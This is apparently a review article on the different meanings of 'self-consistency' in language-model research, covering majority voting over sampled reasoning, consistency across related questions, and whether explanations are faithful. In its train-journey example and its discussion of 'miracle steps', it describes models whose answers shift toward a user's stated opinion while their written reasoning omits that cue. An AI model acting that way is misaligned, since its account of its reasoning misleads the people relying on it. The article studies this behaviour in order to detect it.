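# The meanings of "self-consistency" in research on language model reasoning

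## Three properties that share one name

In research on large language models, "self-consistency" refers to at least three different properties. The first is agreement among a model's answers when it is asked the same question many times. The second is the absence of conflict among its answers to different but related questions. The third is a match between the reasons the model gives for an answer and the effect that changing the question has on its answers.

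All three meanings are in current use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses "self-consistency" as the heading for a method of repeated sampling and voting. In *Incoherent by Design?* (2026), the word means a lack of logical conflict between a model's answers to several moral questions about one scenario. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) use "self-consistency check" for running a model again to test its explanation. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) surveyed the wider literature on consistency in *Consistency in Language Models* and found no agreed definition, and some definitions that contradicted each other. Their survey describes "self-consistency" in one passage as the stability of explanations across similar inputs and in another as the fit between a model's reasoning process and its final answer.

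Confusing these properties does the most harm when people are deciding whether to trust a model's written reasoning. A good score on one property is easy to mistake for a good score on another.

### How a model arrives at different answers to one question

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To write an answer, the program picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of only four words. Its imaginary model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

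Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "all", so in principle the same prompt (the text given to the model) produces the same output every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so "the" comes up about a third of the time. Because each later probability depends on the tokens before it, two samples from the same prompt can differ from the first word and reach opposite answers. Sampling is the usual choice with large models because greedy output tends to be generic and repetitive.

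A setting called temperature, written τ, controls how far the draw spreads beyond the likeliest tokens. The network first computes a raw score uᵢ for each token i, and the probability of that token is

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At τ = 1 the four words have the probabilities above. At τ = 0.5 "all" rises to 0.59, and at τ = 0.1 it reaches 0.95, which is close to greedy decoding. At τ = 10 the four words are nearly level. By convention, "temperature 0" means greedy decoding itself.

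Temperature partly determines how often repeated answers agree. Suppose a model replies with a single word, and at τ = 1 it has an 80% chance of "yes" and a 20% chance of "no". Halving the temperature squares the odds of "yes" from 4:1 to 16:1, which raises its probability to about 94%, even though the model and prompt are the same. An agreement figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the temperature. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives 0.7 to 1.0 as the typical range for voting.

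Setting the temperature to 0 does not remove all the variation in practice. According to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines, the main cause is server load. A server handles many users' requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because of rounding, the sum depends on that order. To judge whether a new prompt caused a different answer, researchers need to know how much answers vary when the prompt stays the same.

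Many models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before the final answer. In an example from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022), the question is how many cars are in a car park that held 3 before 2 more arrived. The trace lists the 3 cars and the 2 arrivals, then adds them to get 5. A model generates a trace token by token, like any other output, and later tokens depend on earlier ones, so the trace can affect the answer. Even so, the trace may or may not accurately describe how the model reached that answer.

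### Correctness, plausibility and faithfulness

An answer is correct if it is true, whatever the model outputs elsewhere. Two other terms describe explanations, and their definitions usually come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people.

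Plausibility and faithfulness can each occur without the other. A text generator trained on human-written explanations will produce explanations like those a person would write, but nothing in that training ties them to the decision they supposedly explain. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a reason, and assumes that the reason drove the prediction. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, since the judge has no cause to doubt it.

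On their account, people cannot grade faithfulness by reading explanations, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Readers' approval measures plausibility instead. Checking answers against a key does not measure faithfulness either, because an explanation can accurately describe how the model reached a wrong answer. If a model's trace adds 35 and 20 to get 45, and the model answers 45 because of that slip, the trace is faithful even though the answer is wrong.

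Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation leaves something out, so a determined critic will nearly always find an input on which it fails. They suggest asking how faithful a kind of explanation is for a given model and task, or for a given range of inputs, and whether that is enough for the intended use.

Consistency is much easier to measure, which probably explains a good deal of its appeal. *From Form(s) to Meaning* (2024) contrasts checking responses against the truth, which measures accuracy, with checking them against each other, which measures consistency. Measuring consistency requires no answer key and often no access to the model's internals.

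### The three senses

*Vote agreement* is the share of samples for one prompt that give the most common final answer. In the notation of *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), with t samples, final answers a₁ to aₜ and most common answer â, it is

s = (1/t) Σᵢ 1[aᵢ = â]

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. As t grows, s approaches the probability of the model's most likely answer at that temperature. With few samples it is a rough estimate: a model that answers "yes" 60% of the time will still do so in at least 8 of 10 samples about one time in six. The measure goes naturally with majority voting, the method that Wang and colleagues named "self-consistency" in 2022, which returns the most common answer. Only final answers enter the count. Two samples agree if both end in "yes", even if one trace has sound arithmetic and the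 other has nonsense.

*Related-query consistency* holds when a model's answers to different but logically or semantically linked prompts do not conflict. Chen, Phang and colleagues (2023), in *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs*, state the ideal for prompts that mean the same thing. Writing g(p) for the model's greedy output on prompt p, and ~ for "means the same as", they require that

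if p ~ q, then g(p) ~ g(q)

for every pair of prompts. Because g is greedy, their definition involves one output per prompt and no voting. Other links between prompts bring other rules. For opposites, Novikova and colleagues give the negation rule, under which a statement is true exactly when its negation is false, so that a model should give opposite verdicts on the two.

*Explanation-behaviour consistency* holds when the reasons a model gives for an answer match how its answers change or stay the same on other inputs. In an example from Madsen and colleagues, if the explanation lists certain words as essential to a prediction, the model should be unable to make that prediction when those words are blanked out. Many researchers present such checks as tests of faithfulness, but Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*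 that they measure only consistency.

### Four questions to ask of any result

Since the word does not settle which property a researcher has measured, it helps to ask:

1. Which outputs does the researcher compare? They may be final answers, whole explanations, or an explanation on one side and later answers on the other.
2. What varies between them? Sometimes only the random draw does. In other designs the researcher rewords the question, reverses it, changes a fact or adds a remark.
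3. Does agreement count for or against the model?
4. What does the researcher take the result to show?

The second question affects the consistency scores as well as their meaning. Novikova and colleagues warn that sampling one prompt repeatedly at a high temperature can exaggerate inconsistency, because it makes the model produce tokens it normally would not. The fourth question leaves the most room for dispute. Anyone with the outputs can check whether two answers match, but drawing a conclusion about confidence, knowledge or faithfulness from the result takes a further argument.

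### A train journey

Suppose a researcher asks a language model whether a train journey from 14:10 to 16:45 takes more than 150 minutes. It takes 155, so the correct answer is yes. The researcher draws ten samples at the same temperature for this question, ten for the opposite question, and ten for the original question with a user's opinion added: "I'm fairly sure it's under two and a half hours."

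| Prompt | "Yes" | "No" | Correct answer | Vote agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 150 minutes? | 8 | 2 | Yes | 0.8 |
| 150 minutes or less? | 7 | 3 | No | 0.7 |
| More than 150 minutes? (with the user's opinion) | 1 | 9 | Yes | 0.9 |

On the first row, eight of ten samples agree, and a majority vote returns the right answer. A researcher who looked only at this row would think the model was fairly confident and see no sign of trouble.

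With the second row included, the model's majority answer is "yes" to both questions, although any journey takes either more than 150 minutes or 150 minutes or less. The two answers contradict each other even though they use the same word, so related-query consistency fails. Single samples often contradict each other too. Pairing each of the ten answers to the first question with each of the ten to the second gives 100 pairs, of which 62 are contradictory (56 yes-yes and 6 no-no). Both answers are right in 24 of the other 38 pairs. In the remaining 14, the answers are consistent but false, because both mean that the journey takes 150 minutes or less.

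A contradiction of this kind is useful because it shows, without anyone checking the timetable, that at least one of the two majority answers is wrong. It does not show which one is wrong or why. The model may lean towards "yes" whatever the question, or it may handle "more than" better than "or less", and the counts are consistent with both explanations.

The user's opinion in the third row is a cue, which is text added to a prompt to push the model towards an answer. Two of the first ten samples were "no" anyway, so one changed answer would have meant little, but a move from two to nine is hard to attribute to chance. Suppose that each of the nine traces counts two hours from 14:10 to 16:10, mistakes the remaining 35 minutes for 25, and concludes that 145 minutes is under the limit, and that none of the ten traces mentions the opinion. According to the traces, the answer depends only on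 the times. But the times are the same in both prompts and most of the answers have changed, so explanation-behaviour consistency fails too. Each trace on its own reads like an ordinary slip in arithmetic. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make this point about answers that shift towards a user's beliefs, noting that each may look coherent by itself and that the shift shows only when someone compares several. Vote agreement doesn't help to detect the shift, because agreement is higher with the cue than without it, even though the majority answer is wrong.

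The shift is also a failure of related-query consistency, because the first and third prompts ask the same thing and the user's opinion does not affect the timetable. The explanation also fails to match the behaviour, because the traces omit the opinion. If the traces had included the user's expectation of a shorter journey and the intention to follow it, the answers would have conflicted just as much, but the explanation would have matched the behaviour.

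Another variation shows why the third of the four questions is necessary. Suppose the researcher drops the opinion and moves the arrival to 16:35, which makes the journey 145 minutes. A trace that calculates the duration from the arrival time implies that the answer should now be "no". If the model answered "yes" all ten times, its majority answer would match its answer for the 16:45 train, and that match would count against the model.

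## Majority voting over sampled reasoning

Wang and colleagues gave majority voting the name "self-consistency" in 2022. They wanted to get more right answers from models, not to test whether a model's written reasoning deserved trust. Earlier researchers had used "consistency" to mean a lack of contradiction in a model's conversation, explanations or factual claims. Wang and colleagues used it to mean agreement among final answers, which they acknowledged was a "slightly different notion".

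### The method of 2022

The method has four steps:

1. Show the model a few worked examples, so that it writes a reasoning trace before its answer.
2. Sample many traces for the same question at a temperature above zero.
3. Take the final answer from each sample (whatever follows "The answer is") and discard the trace.
4. Return the answer that occurs most often.

With m samples and final answers a₁ to aₘ, step 4 returns

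arg maxₐ Σᵢ 1[aᵢ = a]

which is the answer a with the highest count. Dividing that count by m gives the vote agreement.

The method is motivated by the fact that many traces can lead to one answer. In an example from Wang and colleagues, Henry cycles 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model must find the distance between the two stops. Under greedy decoding, Google's PaLM-540B answered 40 because its trace left out the last 15 miles. Two sampled traces reached the right answer, 25. One subtracted 20 and 15 from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20.

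Suppose the model writes the faulty trace 30% of the time and each of the two sound traces 25% of the time. The faulty trace is the most likely single trace, but both sound traces end in 25, so 25 is the more likely answer, at 50% against 30%. Counting answers adds up the probabilities of all the traces that end in the same answer, which statisticians call marginalising over the traces. Wang and colleagues expected sound traces to agree on an answer more often than faulty ones, and the method works only where they do.

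A plain count gives every sample one vote. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each sample by the probability that the model assigned to its whole text. That probability is a product of many numbers below 1, so it shrinks as a trace gets longer, and short traces dominate. To correct for length they took the geometric mean over the K tokens of the output:

w = exp[(1/K) Σₖ log P(tₖ | everything before tₖ)]

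On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths word problems, PaLM-540B scored 59.9% with the raw weights, 74.1% with the length-corrected weights and 74.4% with a plain count. The last two figures are close because the corrected weights were nearly equal for all samples. Wang and colleagues concluded that the model could not distinguish its right solutions from its wrong ones well. Averaging the corrected weights for each answer, instead of adding them, lowered the score to 22.1%, presumably because an answer that appeared only once could then win.

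Greedy decoding scored 56.5% on the same benchmark, so an unweighted majority vote over 40 samples added almost 18 points without further training. The gain was just as large for code-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 (60.1% to 78.0%), but only about three points for UL2, a much smaller model (4.1% to 7.3%). In most cases, the first 5 or 10 samples produced most of the improvement.

Voting has much less to add with newer models. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, found that 15 samples raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 98% to 99.6% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style maths problems. Twenty samples raised the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by 0.4 points on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. Loo used 250 questions for that model, so the gain amounts to one question. (Loo also had a second model pick the most consistent answer, where Wang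 and colleagues simply counted.)

Voting can add little to a score near 100%, and it also fails to correct many of the remaining errors. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports five-sample votes on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. The frontier models gave the same answer all five times on 89% to 95% of the questions, and when they missed a question, they typically gave the same wrong answer in all five samples. For GPT-5, voting corrected 18 wrong answers and changed no correct ones to wrong. Small models were unanimous on only 35% to 45% of questions and gained four to five points from voting. For one 7-billion-parameter model, voting corrected 98 wrong answers but changed 58 correct ones to wrong.

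### The arithmetic of a vote

Take a question with two possible answers, and suppose that each sample is right with probability 0.6, independently of the others. A vote over five samples is correct if three, four or five of them are right:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

Voting therefore raises accuracy from 60% to 68%. If each sample is right with probability 0.4, the same sum gives 0.317, so voting lowers accuracy from 40% to 32%.

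The general result is Condorcet's jury theorem. The proof in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) adds two voters at a time. Two extra votes can change the outcome only if the first n voters split as narrowly as possible and both newcomers side with the minority. Write p for the chance that one vote is right and P(n) for the chance that a majority of n votes is right, with n odd. Then

P(n+2) = P(n) + (2p − 1) × C(n, (n+1)/2) × [p(1 − p)]^((n+1)/2)

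where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. The only factor that can be negative is 2p − 1. When p is above one half, every extra pair of votes helps and P(n) approaches 1. When p is below one half, every extra pair hurts and P(n) approaches 0. For p = 0.6, P(n) is 0.600, 0.648 and 0.683 with one, three and five votes, and about 0.98 with 101.

A model's samples for one fixed prompt are usually independent, though critics of voting sometimes say otherwise, because each draw starts afresh from the same probabilities. Bay and Yearick (2026) checked this in *When More Sampling Hurts*, using a small Llama model that had answered each MATH-500 problem 256 times in each of five sessions. Its success rate on a given problem varied between sessions little more than chance would produce. The problem for voting is that p, the probability that a sample is correct, differs from question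 to question and is not guaranteed to exceed one half on any given one.

With more than two possible answers, p need not exceed one half. Suppose the correct answer comes up 40% of the time. In one case the other 60% of samples scatter evenly over six wrong answers, so that each gets 10%. In the other case they all give the same wrong answer. If ties go to a random choice among the leaders, the chances of a correct vote are:

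| Samples | Errors scatter over six answers | Errors coincide on one answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 32% |
| 40 | 99% | 10% |

When a single sample is right 40% of the time, the result of the vote depends on how likely each wrong answer is. As the number of samples grows, the vote settles on the correct answer if that answer is more likely than each wrong answer taken separately. *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) states this condition for any number of options. If one wrong answer is more likely than the correct one, taking more samples makes the vote more likely to be wrong.

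In Bay and Yearick's data, the small Llama model gave the right answer in more than half of its samples on only 20% of the problems, but the majority vote was right on 45%. More than half of the vote's successes came from problems where most samples were wrong but gave different wrong answers. At least one of the 256 samples was correct on 88% of the problems. The vote stopped improving after about 64 samples, because that was enough to identify the model's most common answer.

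A better rule for choosing among the samples can close only part of that gap. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, gave three open reasoning models 150 recent competition problems and took a majority vote over 16 samples. The vote was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, the correct answer appeared among the 16 samples in only 43% of cases, so no selection rule could have helped in the other 57%.

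### Agreement as a sign of confidence

Researchers have also used vote agreement to estimate a model's confidence in its answer. Wang and colleagues reported that agreement correlated strongly with accuracy on GSM8K, and suggested treating low agreement as a sign of low confidence. *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) extended the idea to longer text. It compares a passage with others sampled from the same model, and treats statements that the samples do not support as likely fabrications. The method does not require a database or access to the model's internals.

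In free text, different strings can have the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) therefore groups answers by meaning before measuring their spread with semantic entropy, −Σ p(c) log p(c), where p(c) is the probability that an answer has meaning c. Semantic entropy is zero when every sample means the same thing, and it rises as the answers spread over more meanings. Other researchers use agreement among samples to decide when to stop sampling or when to pass a question to a more expensive model, and some use votes as a training reward.

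Low agreement is more informative than high agreement. If a question has one correct answer and the most common answer appears in 40% of the samples, at most 40% of the samples can be right. When 90% of the samples agree, either 90% of them are right or at most 10% are, and the level of agreement isn't enough to tell which. Which case is more common depends on how often a model repeats a mistake.

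### Errors that appear in every sample

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call a model's wrong greedy answer a "self-consistent error" if 15 further samples all have the same meaning as that answer. They counted these errors on two sets of factual questions, one on science and one on trivia, for Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their mistakes.

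Tan and colleagues then tested several error detectors. They measured each detector's AUROC, the probability that it gives a random wrong answer a higher error score than a random right one, where guessing scores 0.5. For Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions, semantic entropy scored 0.88 on errors that varied across samples and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. The definition nearly guarantees this drop, because if an error counts as self-consistent only when all samples match, its entropy is close to the minimum and right answers can't have much lower entropy.

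The score of a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations, which does not compare samples, also fell from 0.92 to 0.79. The activations therefore also seem to contain less information about self-consistent errors. Adding the activations of a second model that had read the same answer raised the score to 0.87, probably because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

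### Agreement on hard science questions

Two 2026 studies examined agreement among sampled answers on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, used 265,000 samples that 53 students had collected for a university course, with 50 samples per question at temperature 1. Ding's questions also included some from AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers up to 999. Across twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, the rank correlation between agreement and whether the majority answer was correct ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, where 1 would be a perfect match.

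OpenAI's gpt-4.1 had the highest agreement on GPQA-Diamond but one of the poorest records. Its agreement was 0.8 or more in 77% of the results, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. On the same questions, the smaller gpt-4.1-mini reached that level less often (62%) and was wrong less often when it did (36%). Its overall accuracy was also slightly higher. In a separate comparison, asking gpt-4.1-mini for a reasoning trace lowered its error rate at high agreement from 39% to 28%.

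These figures are somewhat imprecise because the students wrote their own prompts, nobody recorded the exact model versions, and a few of the GPQA answers may be wrong. Ding therefore repeated the comparison on 48 questions with known model versions. Again, gpt-4.1's answers agreed with each other more than gpt-4.1-mini's (0.89 against 0.82 on average), and both models were right on 48% of the questions. A smaller test on Anthropic's models gave similar results. At high agreement, Claude Opus 4.7 was wrong 36% of the time, compared with 20% for the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6.

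Some of the agreement on these questions reflects the letter of an option more than its content. Ding shuffled the four options of 48 questions in two different ways and sampled again. If a model favoured an answer for its content, it should have chosen that answer under its new letter. The majority answer kept the same content across the orderings on only 35% of the questions for gpt-4.1-mini and 56% for gpt-4.1. Detecting this requires comparing related prompts, because repeating one prompt leaves the options in the same order.

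Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how majority voting affects accuracy on each question separately. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered every GPQA-Diamond question at least 64 times. Compared with a single sample, a majority vote over 64 samples lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Yet average accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

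Voting can lower accuracy on most questions and still raise the average. Suppose that, in a set of ten questions, the model favours one wrong answer on six of them and is right only 20% of the time there, while on the other four it is right 60% of the time. A single sample is then right 36% of the time on average. A very large vote gets all six wrong and the other four right, which raises the average to 40%. The 56.6% therefore sounds worse than it is, because losing a small chance of a correct answer counts the same as losing a large one.

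Agreement did not help to identify the questions where voting would do harm. When at least three quarters of Qwen's samples agreed, the majority answer was right 52.5% of the time. For Llama the figure was 28.6%, slightly below its accuracy at low agreement, though Llama was barely better than guessing throughout. Bahuguna also tried a rule that accepted the early majority if six of the first eight samples agreed, and otherwise took the full vote. This rule almost exactly matched the full vote's accuracy with 29% to 37% fewer samples. Ding used about 60% fewer samples by stopping once they agreed, and lost no accuracy. Agreement is thus a reasonable guide to when more samples will no longer change the vote, but that does not mean the answer is right.

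Bahuguna acknowledged having no explanation for why agreement had failed as a guide to correctness. Part of the reason may be how heavily a model's errors concentrate on particular wrong answers. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a model gave each wrong answer to a question, then simulated independent votes with those frequencies. For five open-weight models, the simulation reproduced nearly all of the agreement seen when the vote was wrong. For the gpt-4.1 family, in Ding's data, it reproduced 81% to 93% on GPQA-Diamond and 59% to 78% on AIME, and differences between the students' runs could account for the rest. A steady preference for a wrong answer therefore explains most of the strong agreement on it, though the simulation does not show where that preference comes from.

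### Switching reasoning on and off

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that reasoning models, which write a long trace before they answer, repeat their errors more than ordinary models do, even though a long trace offers many places to diverge. Most comparisons between the two kinds of model also involve differences in training and size. Althoubi avoided this by using Qwen3, whose reasoning mode a user can switch on or off without changing the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training). With the mode off, the 8-billion-parameter version still wrote about 1,200 tokens per MATH-500 problem, against about 5,250 with it on, so the comparison is probably between long reasoning and short working rather than between reasoning and none.

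Althoubi drew eight samples per question and measured how often wrong answers coincide. If a question has n wrong samples, and nₐ of them give the particular wrong answer a, the collision index is

C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

C is the chance that two wrong samples, picked at random, give the same answer. It is 0 when all the wrong answers differ and 1 when they are all the same. Suppose two of eight samples are right and the six wrong ones are 12, 12, 12, 15, 15 and 20. Then C = (3×2 + 2×1 + 0)/(6×5) = 8/30, or about 0.27. If five of the six had been 12, C would be 20/30, or about 0.67. C is calculated only from the wrong answers, so it can rise even when accuracy rises.

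The ten comparisons cover two sizes of Qwen3 on five benchmarks. AMC is another mathematics competition, and MMLU-Pro is a broad test with ten options per question. The last two columns give the share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were right.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Collision index, off | Collision index, on | Mostly wrong, off | Mostly wrong, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
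| MATH-500 | 8B | 0.38 | 0.51 | 11% | 3% |
| MATH-500 | 32B | 0.30 | 0.49 | 12% | 3% |
| AIME | 8B | 0.14 | 0.26 | 80% | 17% |
| AIME | 32B | 0.10 | 0.19 | 79% | 14% |
| AMC | 8B | 0.22 | 0.25 | 31% | 6% |
| AMC | 32B | 0.16 | 0.59 | 31% | 5% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 8B | 0.65 | 0.77 | 47% | 34% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 32B | 0.61 | 0.74 | 39% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 8B | 0.60 | 0.75 | 21% | 15% |
| MMLU-Pro | 32B | 0.59 | 0.77 | 19% | 11% |

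The collision index rose in all ten comparisons. If the switch made no difference, this would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because both model sizes answered the same questions and four of the ten differences are too uncertain to show a rise on their own. Selection could also explain some of the rise, because reasoning removes errors on easier questions and leaves those on harder ones, where a single tempting mistake may be more common. Althoubi therefore repeated the analysis using only questions on which the model made at least two errors in both modes. One comparison had too few such questions, and the index rose in the other nine.

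On MATH-500, an eight-sample vote recovered about the same share of the points that the 8-billion-parameter model missed with one sample, whether reasoning was on or off. The vote gained 5.0 of a possible 15.6 points with reasoning off (about 32%) and 1.6 of a possible 5.2 with it on (about 31%). Althoubi attributes this near-equality to two effects that largely cancel. Reasoning makes errors coincide, which hurts the vote on questions where most samples are wrong, but it also makes such questions rarer, by a factor of 2.7 on average.

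The evidence is weaker for the first of those effects than for the second. On questions where the smaller model got some samples right but most wrong, the vote found the right answer 6.7% of the time with reasoning on and 13.0% with it off. The larger model showed a gap in the same direction, but with reasoning on, so few questions were of this kind that the difference could be due to chance.

Althoubi presents the concentration of errors as the explanation for Bahuguna's result. It can be only part of the explanation, since agreement failed on Bahuguna's models even though neither has a reasoning mode. With reasoning on, agreement still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well in Althoubi's data, with an AUROC of 0.92 for the smaller model on MATH-500 and 0.81 on the other four benchmarks together. Switching reasoning off raised those figures to 0.95 and 0.87. These figures probably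 look so much better than the results on GPQA-Diamond alone because they pool easy questions with hard ones.

Giving more weight to samples that looked more reliable did not help either. Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting the votes, in 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark, and none beat a plain count by more than chance could explain. Wang and colleagues had found much the same four years earlier with a single kind of weight.

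### What happens to the traces

With enough samples, a vote very accurately identifies the answer a model gives most often to one prompt at one temperature. Estimating the probability that this answer is right requires knowing how often the same model has been right at that level of agreement on similar questions with known answers. Another model's record is a poor substitute, since the error rates above range from 20% for one Claude model to 48% for gpt-4.1 on the same benchmark.

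Majority voting counts only final answers, so the vote is not direct evidence about any single trace, and correct answers sometimes follow from bad traces. In an example from Wang and colleagues, PaLM-540B was asked whether Albany, Georgia is the most populous Albany in the United States. It correctly answered "no" in a trace that compared the populations of two Albanys. Both population figures were inaccurate, but the answer counted as much as any other sample's.

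In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), researchers on Google's Minerva project read model solutions with correct final answers and estimated that about 8% contained incomplete or incorrect reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorted flawed solutions with correct answers from a small Qwen3 model into types. In some, the error doesn't affect the answer. For example, the model finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value. In others, which contain what the researchers call a "miracle step", a muddled derivation breaks off and the correct value appears without support.

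A right answer can still be indirect evidence of a sound trace, and the evidence is stronger when an unsound trace is less likely to reach the same answer. Suppose 60% of a model's traces are sound and always end in the right answer, while the other 40% are unsound and end in a guess. On a yes-or-no question, half of the guesses are right, so a quarter of the right answers (20 out of every 80) come from unsound traces. If the answer is instead a whole number up to 999, guesses are rarely right, so almost all the right answers come from sound traces.

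Even this inference concerns only whether the steps are sound. A sound trace may still be unfaithful if the model settled on the answer in some other way and the steps merely lead to the same place. A miracle step raises that suspicion because the written steps cannot have produced the value that follows them. The same thing could happen in a derivation with no visible gap, and ten samples that all end in the same answer would not reveal it. Detecting it takes experiments that alter the trace or the question and check whether the answer changes.

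## Consistent answers to related questions

A majority vote uses answers to one prompt, so it cannot show whether the model would answer a reworded question differently. Researchers were already studying this kind of inconsistency when the voting method was named "self-consistency" in 2022.

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, tested BERT and similar models, which fill in a blank in a sentence. They gave each model pairs such as "Seinfeld originally aired on ..." and "Seinfeld premiered on ..." and checked whether it named the same network both times. The test set has 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, such as a person's birthplace or employer. The most consistent model, BERT-large, gave matching answers to 61.1% of the pairs and was right 48.1% of the time. They measured accuracy separately because consistent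 answers can be wrong. One baseline, which always gives the most common answer for a relation, such as the same network for every show, is 100% consistent but 23.1% accurate.

Answers to questions with different meanings can conflict too. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a question-answering model called Macaw, which answered "yes" to "Is a sparrow a bird?" and "Does a bird have feet?" but "no" to "Does a sparrow have feet?". Any two of these answers could be true together, but all three could not. Mitchell and colleagues used "self-consistency" to mean the absence of such contradictions. They tested Macaw on a collection of facts and rules about animals and plants from *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021). The smaller of two versions broke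 about 17% of the rules that applied to its answers, and the larger broke about 13%.

### The rules between answers

Write a(s) for a model's answer, "yes" or "no", to the question whether statement s is true. Four common constraints are:

| Constraint | Rule | A violation |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | If s and t mean the same, a(s) = a(t) | "Yes" to "Did the show premiere on NBC?" and "no" to "Did the show first air on NBC?" |
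| Negation | a(s) = yes exactly when a(not s) = no | "Yes" to "Is an albatross an organism?" and to "Is an albatross not an organism?" |
| Symmetry | If R is a relation that holds in both directions, a(x R y) = a(y R x) | "Yes" to "Does A contradict B?" and "no" to "Does B contradict A?" |
| Transitivity | If a(p → q) = yes and a(q → r) = yes, then a(p → r) = yes | Sparrows are birds and birds have feet, but sparrows have none |

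Llama 2 70B gave the albatross answers, which Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) cite in a survey, *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning*. Pres and colleagues have since proposed treating all such rules as cases of one general procedure.

A rule of the form "if L, then R" tests a model only when the model accepts L. Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, therefore defined the conditional violation rate

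τ = (cases where the model accepts L but not R) / (cases where the model accepts L)

and Kassner and colleagues took 1 − τ as their consistency score. The choice of denominator matters a great deal. Li and colleagues trained a BERT model to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, then swapped the sentences. The model broke the symmetry rule on 18% of all pairs, but on 60% of the pairs where it had found a contradiction in at least one order. A model that never found a contradiction would never break the rule. Similarly, a model that answered "no" to everything would satisfy every rule like "if X is a dog, X has a tail". Kassner and colleagues added weak rules in the opposite direction to discourage that solution.

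A model that does well on one consistency test may do poorly on another. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, asked models which of two summaries was more coherent. Mistral-7B's preferences contained no cycle (such as A over B, B over C and C over A) in 95% of sampled sets of five summaries, but the model kept its preference in only 60% of pairs when the two summaries were swapped. A habit of choosing whichever summary comes first could produce both figures, because it creates no cycles if every pair keeps the summaries in the same overall order.

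### Predicting one's own output

Chen and colleagues start from the general rule that prompts with the same meaning should get outputs with the same meaning, then narrow it to two cases that matter for multi-step reasoning. For example, to find the running time of the best film of 2022, a model has to choose a film along the way, so it needs some access to what it would answer if asked only for the film.

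Write f(p′, p) for the prompt made by putting p into the blank of a template p′. One template is "Given the prompt '_', my next 3 words would be". *Hypothetical consistency* requires that

g(p) ~ g(f(p′, p))

where g(p) is the greedy output as before. In words, the model's prediction of its own output has to match that output.

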